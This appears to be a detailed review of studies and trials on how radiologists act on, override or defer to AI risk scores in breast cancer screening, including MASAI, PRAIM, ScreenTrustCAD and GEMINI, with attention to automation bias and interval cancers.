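No real reader accepts half of the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice, so the two extremes are best read as outer limits. In the model, readers also respond the same way to a borderline score as to a very high one, which Frazer and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

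### Comparing the designs

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million examinations. Nine were simulations, and four observed software in use. A ratio of 1 in the table means no change from reading without software, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Design | Cancers found | Recalls | Fewer initial readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, including decision referral | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19–63% |
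| Software as an independent reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 23–50% |
| Marks and scores on the screen | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | none |

Triage looks best, but its detection rate held steady partly because the researchers had chosen thresholds that would preserve it. The fall in recalls is more informative, though a radiologist can't raise a false alarm about a mammogram that nobody reads. In one Swedish simulation, leaving mammograms with low scores unread reduced recall from 3.60% to 2.81% and cancers found from 127 to 121. Leibig's study also fits poorly with the other pooled studies. The review used its unweighted counts, which gave it about 30 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and its comparison is with one reader instead of two.

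Using software as an independent reader creates far more disagreements for people to resolve. Arbitrations rose by 270% in one simulation of British and Hungarian screening and by 305% in an Australian one, where a stricter threshold cut the increase to 113%. Yet the recall rate in the Australian simulation fell slightly, from 3.38% to 3.14%. Taken at face value, this would mean arbiters dismiss nearly all of the software's additional flags.

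But nobody in the simulation considered those flags. Where there had been no arbitration, the researchers used the stored decision of the second radiologist, who had read the mammogram without software and usually found it normal. Frazer and colleagues warn against this substitution because a cancer that is hard for one reader to see tends to be hard for the other. A later study that Sossavi and colleagues cite found that simulated arbitration understates the software's effect on detection and recall.

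The main limit of all such simulations is that they rely on decisions radiologists made without the score, so they can't show whether a high score would have prompted a second look or a low one would have settled a doubt. The mix of cases would also change if software removed most of the normal examinations. Radiologists would then see more cancers per hundred mammograms than they did when they made the stored decisions, and might judge borderline cases differently.

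### What the disagreements look like

Retrospective reviews can at least show which cases radiologists and software disagree about. The most representative evidence comes from whole screening populations. In Frazer and colleagues' data, the top tenth of scores contained 92.7% of the cancers found at screening, and radiologists found the other 76 or so despite their lower scores. The same tenth contained 42.2% of the interval cancers, in about 121 women, nearly all of whom the programme had sent home. To catch those cancers, a reader would have had to pick these women out from roughly 13,800 others in the top tenth who had no cancer.

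More detailed reviews use enriched sets, to which researchers have added extra cancers, or sets of patients already chosen for biopsy. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,829 examinations in sets where 14% to 30% of cases were cancers. Readers in most of these sets had recalled 43.2% of cases on average, more than ten times the recall rate in Norway. The researchers selected 15 cancers that the software Lunit had scored below 10 out of 100 but at least one reader had recalled, and 11 that Lunit had scored 10 or higher but at least one reader had not recalled. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26.

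The cancers missed by the software were smaller than those missed by readers, with a median size of 9 mm compared with 21 mm. The radiologists rated the readers' misses as very likely malignant in 32.5% of their assessments, compared with 19.5% for the software's misses. They also reported calcifications more often in the readers' misses (27% versus 18%). Only the difference in size was statistically significant, and the radiologists agreed poorly with one another about what they saw. A cancer counted as missed by readers if just one of several had missed it, so the 21 mm median may include large cancers that other readers caught.

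Han, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, studied 194 lesions from a Korean clinic, all with tissue results. A radiologist had rated each lesion without the software, as either low suspicion (BI-RADS 4A) or higher suspicion (4B or 4C). The counts below, calculated from their results, show how many lesions were malignant.

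| Radiologist's rating | Lunit score below 35 | Lunit score 35 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Low suspicion | 10 of 60 (17%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Higher suspicion | 8 of 41 (20%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |

The radiologist's assessment and the software's score both help predict cancer, and in each row the cancer rate is higher among lesions with high scores. But a low score would have been a poor reason to cancel a biopsy. One in five lesions that the radiologist found suspicious but the software scored low was malignant, well above the risk of just over 2% at which the low-suspicion category starts. These percentages don't apply to screening, where most women have no lesion that warrants a biopsy.

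Calcifications were common in both kinds of disagreement. Ten of the 16 low-suspicion lesions with high scores were clusters of tiny calcifications without a mass, and 9 of the 16 were benign. Of the 41 more suspicious lesions with low scores, 38 had calcifications, mostly faint or dot-like ones. Within that group, the score did not help distinguish cancers, which averaged 13.4, from benign lesions, which averaged 10.9. The reviews don't support a simple rule such as trusting the software on calcifications and the radiologist on masses.

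### What the reader may know that the software doesn't

Radiologists often compare a mammogram with earlier ones. A lump that has looked the same for six years is less worrying than one that wasn't there two years ago, but software that analyses only the current images can't tell them apart. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* lists this as a limitation of its model and notes that radiologists avoid some false alarms by comparing images over time.

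Frazer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images in the programme, their software beat the full system of two readers and an arbiter. At later visits it beat only the average individual reader. First-time attenders also differ from returning women in other ways, such as age, so the missing images may not account for the whole difference. The results still suggest that a radiologist has less reason to overrule a score at a woman's first visit than at later ones.

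Earlier benign biopsies and operations also matter because they leave scars and markers that show on the image. At Johns Hopkins, for example, women whose scans were labeled "elevated" had cancer less often if they had such a history.

Radiologists may also recall a woman because of a symptom. At the German centre with the unusually high recall rate, they had to recall anyone with a lump that could be felt, whatever the mammogram looked like. Such a lump is close to Meehl's broken leg. If the woman's score was low, a retrospective study that stores only the recall decision will count her case as a disagreement, even though the score had no bearing on the decision.

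## The randomised trial: how MASAI readers used and overrode the scores

In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), radiologists saw the score as they read, so the results include any effect the score had on their judgement, whereas simulations rely on assumptions about how radiologists would respond. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to reading with software support or to ordinary double reading. Only 172 of the women who came for screening opted out.

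### One mammogram through the trial

Nearly all the women came for routine screening, at four sites in southwest Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to one of the two groups after a radiographer had taken the images. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group it was, but the radiologists did. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit in Malmö and could read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's list to open.

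In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, and the second could see the first's verdict, as is usual in the region. In the other group, Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. About 7% of examinations scored 10, slightly below the 10% intended in the scale's design.

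The radiologist saw the score on the worklist and again on the monitor. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas of the image and rate each one. It hid these marks at first, and radiologists were instructed to switch them on only after reading the images unaided. For lower scores, the researchers left the marks out to limit distraction and false alarms.

The software put an extra label on examinations that scored above 9.8, roughly the top 1%. The researchers told radiologists to recall these women "except for obvious false positives". No other rule in the trial linked a score to recall, so a radiologist could pass a mammogram with a score as high as 9.5 as normal without breaking any instruction. Radiologists could send any difficult case to a consensus meeting. They could also recall a woman because she reported a symptom such as a lump, if they could not safely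 call her mammogram normal.

### What the radiologists did with the scores

Lång and colleagues published an interim safety analysis in 2023, after about 80,000 women had joined the trial, with a breakdown by score for the software group. The table combines some of their rows and leaves out 306 women whose examinations the software failed to score.

| Score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women | Share of recalled women with cancer |
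|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (one reader) | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 8–9 (one reader) | 6,351 | 181 (2.8%) | 30 | 4.7 | 16.6% |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 416 (14.5%) | 208 | 72.3 | 50.0% |
| Top 1%, included in the row above | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 277.6 | 72.0% |

Radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in the top 1% and did not recall the other 301, even though their instructions favoured recall. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, by the end of the trial, radiologists had recalled 38.9% of the 655 women who received this label, which leaves about 400 who were not recalled.

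It's hard to say how many of these dismissals went against the instruction, since it made an exception for obvious false positives and neither report gives the radiologists' reasons. Perhaps most of the false positives were obvious, such as a harmless lump that had looked the same for years, or the radiologists may have interpreted "obvious" broadly. Each dismissal did at least involve two radiologists, though the second knew what the first had decided.

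Radiologists also overrode many scores in the other direction. They recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, including 114 because of symptoms the women had reported. Symptoms accounted for only 11 of the 416 recalls among women with a score of 10. The symptom recalls are broken-leg overrides, based on information the software doesn't have. The interim report doesn't divide the 114 between scores of 1–7 and 8–9, but even if all of them had scores of 1–7, radiologists recalled another 145 women in that range because of something on the images.

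Only 6 of the 259 women recalled with scores of 1–7 had cancer, or one in 43, compared with one in two of those recalled with a score of 10.

### Were the dismissals reasonable?

Recalling all 490 women in the top 1% would have found cancer in at least 136 of them, or 28%, slightly more than the 24.8% of recalled women who had cancer under ordinary double reading. But the 28% is an average that includes the women the radiologists did recall, so it can't show whether they should also have recalled the other 301. That depends on how many of those 301 had cancer, and the interim analysis came too early to include any follow-up.

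The Norwegian archive study of Vara allows a very rough estimate of how many of the 301 dismissed women in MASAI would have had an interval cancer. Its counts imply that, among examinations scored in the top 1% that led to no cancer diagnosis at screening, about 2.3% preceded an interval cancer. At that rate, about 7 of the 301 women would have had one. Recalling all 301 would then have meant about 43 recalls per cancer and raised the overall recall rate from 2.2% to 2.9%. A programme that wants at least one cancer per 20 recalls would reject recalling all 301.

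The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because Vara is a different product, the Norwegian radiologists had not seen its scores, and interval cancers do not include slow-growing tumours found at the next screening round. Still, the estimate makes the dismissals look defensible as a policy, even if a few of them missed a cancer.

### Using bias on purpose

The MASAI team wanted the score to sway radiologists, whereas many designers of screening workflows worry about this influence and some show the score only at the consensus meeting. If cancer is very rare among low-scoring mammograms, a radiologist who knows this should ask for stronger evidence before recalling someone, which would avoid needless recalls. To avoid misses, she should also look harder at high-scoring mammograms and act on weaker signs if cancer is common in that group. Hernström and colleagues call this influence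 a "beneficial bias".

The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds of cancer after seeing a finding = odds before × strength of the finding.

Suppose a radiologist notices a distortion that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In the trial, screening found cancer in 0.2 per 1,000 women with scores of 1–7 and in 72 per 1,000 women who scored 10. The distortion would raise the chance of cancer to about 0.4% for a woman in the first group and about 61% for a woman in the second, so the radiologist could reasonably recall only the second woman.

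This calculation assumes that the finding adds new information. Often it doesn't, because the software has analysed the same image and may have given a high score because of the distortion. A radiologist who treats the score and her own impression as separate warnings would then count the same evidence twice and be too confident. Likewise, if the software has missed a tumour, its low score is a poor reason to doubt a radiologist who can see it.

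The results don't show directly whether the bias worked as planned. Recall rose steeply with the score, from 0.9% to 14.5%, but it would have risen even if radiologists had ignored the score, because a spiky mass both raises the score and makes radiologists suspicious. Measuring the score's effect would require a comparison with radiologists who read similar mammograms without one. The control group could provide that comparison, but the researchers did not run the software on its images during the trial.

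The MASAI team has since begun to compare women with the same score across the two groups, by scoring the control group's mammograms afterwards. Lång describes this in an interview with Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, which followed the final results in January 2026. If the theory is right, radiologists who saw the scores should have raised fewer false alarms at low scores and missed fewer cancers at high ones. The analysis was still under way at the time of the interview.

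Hernström and colleagues also suggest that radiologists learned to trust the software. Cancer detection was 20% higher than in the control group in the interim analysis and 29% higher in the full trial, and in the meantime radiologists had been finding out which recalled women had cancer. The recall figures for the top 1% give this explanation little support. Radiologists recalled 38.6% of the women who received the label in the first phase and about 40% of those who received it later (about 66 of 165, subtracting the interim counts from the final ones). If they had come to trust the software much more, the share would probably have risen further. Trust may have grown in other ways, for instance in how they treated the marks. The rise from 20% to 29% may also be partly chance, since detection in the control group fell slightly over the same period.

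### False alarms are the wrong test for missed cancers

In the full trial, 772 women in the software group and 765 in the control group had a false alarm. The rate had also been equal at the interim stage. Lång and colleagues concluded from this that seeing the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, though an equal false-alarm rate is weak evidence for that.

When automation bias leads a radiologist to miss a tumour with a low score, the false-alarm rate does not rise. A radiologist who always deferred to low scores would raise fewer false alarms than before, and so would appear to improve by this measure.

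Even the unchanged total of needless recalls is hard to interpret. One radiologist instead of two read 92% of the software group's examinations, and Lång and colleagues note that single reading by itself leads to fewer false alarms. They also expected low scores to reduce them further. If both effects occurred, something else must have added false alarms to offset them, and deference to high scores is an obvious candidate. Hernström and colleagues' breakdown by age hints that the total conceals differences between the groups, with more false alarms in the software group than in the control group from the age of 60.

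Missed cancers at low scores are the larger concern. Among women with scores of 1–7, radiologists found one cancer per 5,000 or so examinations, roughly a year's reading for many of the participating radiologists. They knew from the score that a cancer was unlikely, the software marked nothing, and no second radiologist would read the examination after them. Laboratory results give some reason to worry. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists found fewer cancers with software support than without it.

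A reader may also miss a tumour with a low score for reasons other than automation bias. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 949 cancers that double reading had found, of which 69 had scores below 10. Only one of the two radiologists had flagged the examination in 21 of those 69 cases. If just one of the two, chosen at random, had read each examination, about 10 of the 69 cancers would have been missed even with no score on display. In MASAI, examinations with scores below 10 had one reader instead of two, and that reader knew the score, so either change could explain any additional misses.

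The software group had more cancers of most types than the control group but fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 compared with 40. These tumours are often faint on a mammogram and more likely than most to appear between screening rounds. Hernström and colleagues consider whether lobular cancers tend to get low scores, but an earlier retrospective study did not find this. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

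### Interval cancers and what non-inferiority means

Missed cancers show up mainly as interval cancers, the trial's pre-specified primary outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the result in January 2026, after at least two years of follow-up. The table shows this result alongside the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

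| | Software group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. They were prepared to accept up to 20% more interval cancers because the software would save a lot of reading time. The interval cancer rate in the software group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the 1.20 limit, so the software workflow met the non-inferiority criterion.

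An increase of more than about 18%, or roughly 0.3 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, is therefore unlikely. The result doesn't establish that interval cancers fell, because the observed difference was 11 women and the confidence interval includes both a substantial reduction and a modest increase. Lund University and some news reports nevertheless present the 12% difference as a reduction due to the software. No trial result can show whether 20% was the right margin, because that is an ethical question about how many late diagnoses are acceptable in exchange for a 44% cut in reading.

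Passing the test also doesn't rule out harm at low scores. Suppose that radiologists reading alone missed 10 tumours with low scores that ordinary double reading would have found, while high scores and marks helped them catch 21 that would otherwise have become interval cancers. The total would drop from 93 to 82, as it did in the trial. A programme would want to know about the 10, because it might be able to prevent those misses and still catch the 21. But a workflow that harmed nobody could produce the same totals. Counting the interval cancers at each score in both groups would help, and so should the detailed review by Lång's team, which is checking which interval cancers were already visible on the earlier mammogram.

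The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came more from finding additional cancers at screening than from having fewer interval cancers. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%) in the software group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. If the software group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, which is about two-thirds of the increase.

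Doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the software group than in the control group, counting those found at screening and between screening rounds. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours at the start, and a difference of 65 is probably too large to be due to chance. The next screening round will presumably find tumours like some of these in the control group. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, meaning tumours that would never have caused trouble.

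The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the software led to earlier detection or more overdiagnosis. Nearly all the additional invasive tumours were no larger than 2 cm, and most had not spread to the lymph nodes, as would be expected with earlier detection. Low-grade in situ cancer, the type most associated with overdiagnosis, was no more common. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. The software group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers over 2 cm (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. The team plans to follow both groups into the next screening round, where earlier detection should lead to fewer advanced cancers in the software group.

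### What the trial can't separate

MASAI changed several things at once. In the software group, examinations were sorted for reading by one or two radiologists, who saw a score, could switch on marks and had an instruction about the top 1%. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes. The marks might account for all the additional cancers found, while the visible scores contributed nothing or even did some harm. Testing this would take more groups, such as one with the same sorting but hidden scores.

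Hiding the marks at first let radiologists form an opinion without them, though not without the score. The effect of this precaution is unknown. Neither of the first two trial reports gives the number of decisions that changed once the marks were shown, which would have directly measured reliance on them.

According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using software support in screening, and Lång describes adopting it as little more than connecting the software to existing systems. But a region that showed marks from the start, or left out the top-1% instruction, would be using a workflow that MASAI didn't test.

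The trial was also limited to one reading unit, one model of X-ray machine and one version of one company's software. The unit recalled only about 2% of women even without software, so its radiologists were used to dismissing suspicious findings. Radiologists in a programme that recalls 10% might act on far more of the top-1% labels. In the full trial, 14 of the 16 radiologists had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and according to the interim report, only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Lång and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to less experienced radiologists, who raise more false alarms.

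The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies, not the software company, paid for the trial. Two of the researchers, Lång and Ingvar Andersson, were among the radiologists who read the mammograms, and Lång knew the interim results before enrolment ended. The same radiologists read for both groups, so anything they learned from the software's marks could also have improved their reading of the control group's mammograms. That would make the software's benefit look smaller than it was.

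The radiologists also worked before the trial's results were known, which may have kept them sceptical of the scores. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance and, over time, more harmful automation bias.

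## Prospective studies in working breast screening programmes

In MASAI, radiologists saw the score before they judged the mammogram, so nobody can count the decisions it changed. In several studies in ordinary screening services, radiologists gave their own opinion before they or their colleagues learned what the software had flagged, so the researchers could track the outcome of each disagreement. None of these studies assigned women to groups at random, which matters most for the largest of them, the German study PRAIM.

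### PRAIM: a tag before reading and an alert after it

In PRAIM, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from 461,818 women who took part between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the workflow as independent double reading, with a consensus meeting for flagged examinations. For every examination, each radiologist could choose between the usual viewing software and a viewer made by Vara.

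Vara's software used decision referral, but radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged the lowest-scoring 57% as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in the worklist before they opened the images. The highest-scoring 1.5% triggered a safety-net alert, which the viewer displayed only if the radiologist had called the examination normal. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining examinations got neither a tag nor an alert.

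Radiologists see an alert only after they have given an opinion, so the share of alerts they accept measures reliance in the strict sense. PRAIM has no such measure for the tag, because radiologists see it before the reading.

### Following the alerts

For 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists reported in Vara's viewer. The table follows the alerts in this group.

| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
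|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert displayed, because a radiologist had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus meeting recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half of those they saw. The consensus meeting then dropped another 536 that a radiologist had accepted, so about three-quarters of the displayed alerts ended without a recall.

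Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the group. These recalls found 204 cancers, of which 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS. The PRAIM researchers write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be a little too strong, because an alert responds to one radiologist's verdict, and the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same women independently.

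Whether radiologists were right to reject the 1,156 alerts is unknown. The researchers plan to check after two to three years of follow-up, but no interval-cancer results from PRAIM appear to have come out by October 2026. If the rough 2.3% interval-cancer rate applied earlier to MASAI's dismissals held here, about 27 of the 1,156 women would have cancer. A programme that wanted at least one cancer per 20 recalls would recall them all only if at least 58 had cancer. The true figure could be lower than 27 if radiologists judged well on their second look, or higher once tumours found at the next screening round are included.

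### Going against the "normal" tag

Radiologists also overruled some of the software's normal tags. Of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the Vara group, they sent 8,032 to a consensus meeting. The meetings led to 1,905 recalls, and 20 of the recalled women had cancer, a very low yield of about one cancer per 95 recalls.

The control group consists of women whose mammograms neither radiologist reported in Vara's viewer. The software also scored these mammograms and would have tagged 107,164 of them as normal. The rates below are calculated directly from the published counts, without adjusting for differences between the groups.

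| Per 10,000 examinations tagged normal | Vara group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 519 | 509 |
| Recalled | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsied | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancer found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If the Vara group had matched the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the tagged examinations instead of 20. Automation bias is one explanation, since the tag may have reassured radiologists who would otherwise have caught the other 16. But this fits poorly with the upper rows of the table, which show that radiologists who could see the tag sent just as many of these women to a consensus meeting and recalled slightly more of them. The gap appears only at biopsy. The tag might have made doctors less willing to take a tissue sample, or fewer of the recalled women in the Vara group might have had cancer. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference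 is also barely larger than chance would usually produce.

Confounding is also possible, because the radiologists decided which examinations went into which group. A radiologist who noticed something worrying in a tagged examination and switched to the ordinary viewer to report it could have moved a cancer into the control group. The groups were also not fully separate, since some control radiologists had probably seen the tag in the worklist before they switched.

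Even on the worst interpretation, the tag led to about 16 missed cancers in a group where alerts led to the detection of as many as 204. A programme would still want to know whether the tag really causes missed cancers, because it could drop the tag and keep the alerts.

The tag may have saved time. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net examinations. But the researchers could measure times only in Vara's viewer. Tagged examinations are also mostly easy ones that radiologists would have read quickly anyway, so the difference in reading times doesn't measure how much time the tag saved.

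The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, recall would have been 15% lower than in the control group and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, so both sides of the comparison leave out any tumours they missed in tagged examinations.

### How the choice of viewer distorts the comparison

The PRAIM team learned during the study that some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read all the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first lacked a zoom that enlarged all four images together, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another, which was awkward at consensus meetings. This switching left the control group with a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms. The software tagged 59.4%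 of examinations as normal in the Vara group and 53.3% in the control group.

The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They estimated each examination's probability *e* of being in the Vara group, given who read it and whether it had a tag, then weighted Vara examinations by 1 − *e* and control examinations by *e*. Radiologists who used both viewers therefore contribute the most to the result, while those who nearly always used the same one contribute little.

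| | Vara group, raw | Control group, raw | Vara group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall was 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

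The weighting reversed two results: in the raw figures, the Vara group had more recalls and a lower PPV than the control group. To test the method, the researchers applied it to a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and it gave a difference of 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the test could not have ruled out a bias equal to more than half of the reported benefit. However, the known bias shifted cancers into the control group, so if the weighting removed only part of it, the software's benefit would be larger than reported.

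More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that may be due to chance. The authors include Vara staff.

### ScreenTrustCAD: one panel, two kinds of flag

In PRAIM, a radiologist had to decide whether to abandon their own opinion, whereas in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, a panel decided whether to act on flags from two radiologists and Lunit's software. All three read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently between April 2021 and June 2022, and a flag from any of them sent the examination to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the 5,489 flagged examinations by which of the three had flagged them. The last column is calculated from their counts.

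| Flagged by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers (PPV of recall) | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) | 283 |

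The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the software. Yet the software's flags led to the detection of about 10 cancers per 1,000 women flagged, compared with about 5 for the single radiologist's flags.

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that one of the women whom only the software had flagged, a 55-year-old, had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had spread to a lymph node.

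Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the panel relied too little on the software. Diagnostic Imaging quotes them describing "differential reliance" on software and colleagues, and warning that this may make the software look less useful than it is. If the panel had acted on the software's flags as readily as on a single radiologist's, it would have recalled about 268 of those women instead of 86.

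But the panel may have recognised most of the software's false alarms and still recalled nearly all the flagged women who had cancer, and the figures would look much the same. The 22% is an average over the 86 women the panel recalled, so we can infer little from it about the 1,800 it did not. The researchers suggest that the signs the software flagged may have been subtler, which would lead even a panel that trusted the software to recall fewer women.

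The difference between 10 and 5 cancers per 1,000 flags is also uncertain, because it is based on only 19 and 9 cancers and could be due to chance. For invasive cancers alone, Diagnostic Imaging reports PPVs of 13% for the software's flags and about 3% for the single radiologist's. That works out at 10 or 11 invasive cancers from the software's flags and 8 from the radiologist's, or between 5 and 6 per 1,000 flags compared with about 4.

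The table gives clearer evidence that the panel deferred too much to colleagues. The panel recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged but the software had not, and found 18 cancers, one per 35 recalls. When both radiologists had flagged a woman but the software had not, the panel recalled more than half of the women and found cancer in one in 40.

### What would settle it

To choose between the two interpretations, researchers would have to find out how many of the 1,800 women whose software flags the panel dismissed later had cancer. They could start with interval cancers, comparing the rate in this group with the rates in the 1,595 women whose single-radiologist flags the panel also dismissed and in women whom nobody flagged. The comparison is needed because, at the Norwegian rate, about three of any 1,800 screened women would have an interval cancer anyway. Researchers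 should also check whether the tumour appeared where the software had marked the image, because dismissing the mark was not a mistake if the tumour grew elsewhere.

A fair test of under-reliance would examine the roughly 182 additional women whom a more trusting panel would have recalled, presumably those with the most suspicious images. If at least 9 of them had cancer, recalling them would have met a standard of one cancer per 20 recalls.

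Follow-up has to be long enough to catch slow-growing tumours. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counts a high-scoring mammogram as correctly called normal only if the woman was still free of cancer after two further screening rounds, up to six years later. To avoid the wait, a programme could offer extra imaging to a random sample of the women it does not recall.

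### Panels that recalled more, and panels that recalled just as few

Until such follow-up exists, results from other panels offer a partial check. If the Stockholm panel was dismissing many cancers, a panel that recalled more of the women flagged by the software should find more cancers.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added Transpara to double reading for 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Every examination with a score of 10 went to the consensus meeting. The radiologists read without the score but learned it at the meeting. Double reading alone would have sent 1,403 examinations to the meeting, leading to 689 recalls and 105 detected cancers. The software added 861 examinations, which led to 149 more recalls and 10 more detected cancers.

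*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in the GEMINI study, which included 10,889 women at NHS Grampian in Scotland. Radiologists first completed their normal double reading, including arbitration, without the software, Mia. If they decided against recall but Mia flagged the examination for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the software's marks visible. They reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers.

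| Examinations flagged by the software alone | Flags | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 17.3% | 6.7% | 12 |

The German panel recalled nearly four times the share of these women that the Stockholm panel did, but found about as many cancers per 1,000 flags. This is weak evidence that the Stockholm panel filtered well, because the German figure is based on 10 cancers and the true rate could plausibly be half or double that observed. The three services also used different products with different thresholds. The software flagged about 5% of all examinations in Stockholm, 8% in the German unit and 15% in Grampian.

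PRAIM's alerts led to far more cancers, about 91 per 1,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold, since an alert required a score in the top 1.5%. Some may come from women whom the other radiologist had already flagged. In Stockholm, too, the yield was ten times as high when one radiologist agreed with the software as when neither did.

Lehnen and colleagues also examined which cancers the software and the radiologists missed. Of the ten cancers that only the software flagged, nine were invasive, all of a hormone-sensitive, slowly dividing type with a relatively good outlook. Radiologists flagged 13 cancers that the software scored below 10. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors most breast cancer drugs target. One was in a 65-year-old woman whose mammogram scored 2, and only one of her two readers had noticed it. Under MASAI's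 rules, a single radiologist would have read her mammogram, knowing that the score was low.

The study is also relevant to MASAI's shortfall in lobular cancers. Transpara gave 13 of the 14 purely lobular tumours a score of 10, while an average radiologist flagged 7. The manufacturer says this version was essentially the one MASAI used, so low scores are unlikely to explain the shortfall. All these numbers are small, and the researchers present them as descriptive.

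### Why readers dismiss the software's flags

GEMINI is unusual because a member of the team timed the reviews and the researchers recorded why readers dismissed flags. For 53.6% of the 1,290 dismissed flags, the readers had compared the images with earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. In 30.2%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7.0% it was calcium in a blood vessel. Scars and other traces of surgery accounted for 2.6%.

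More than half of the dismissals therefore rested on information that the software didn't use. These come close to Meehl's broken leg.

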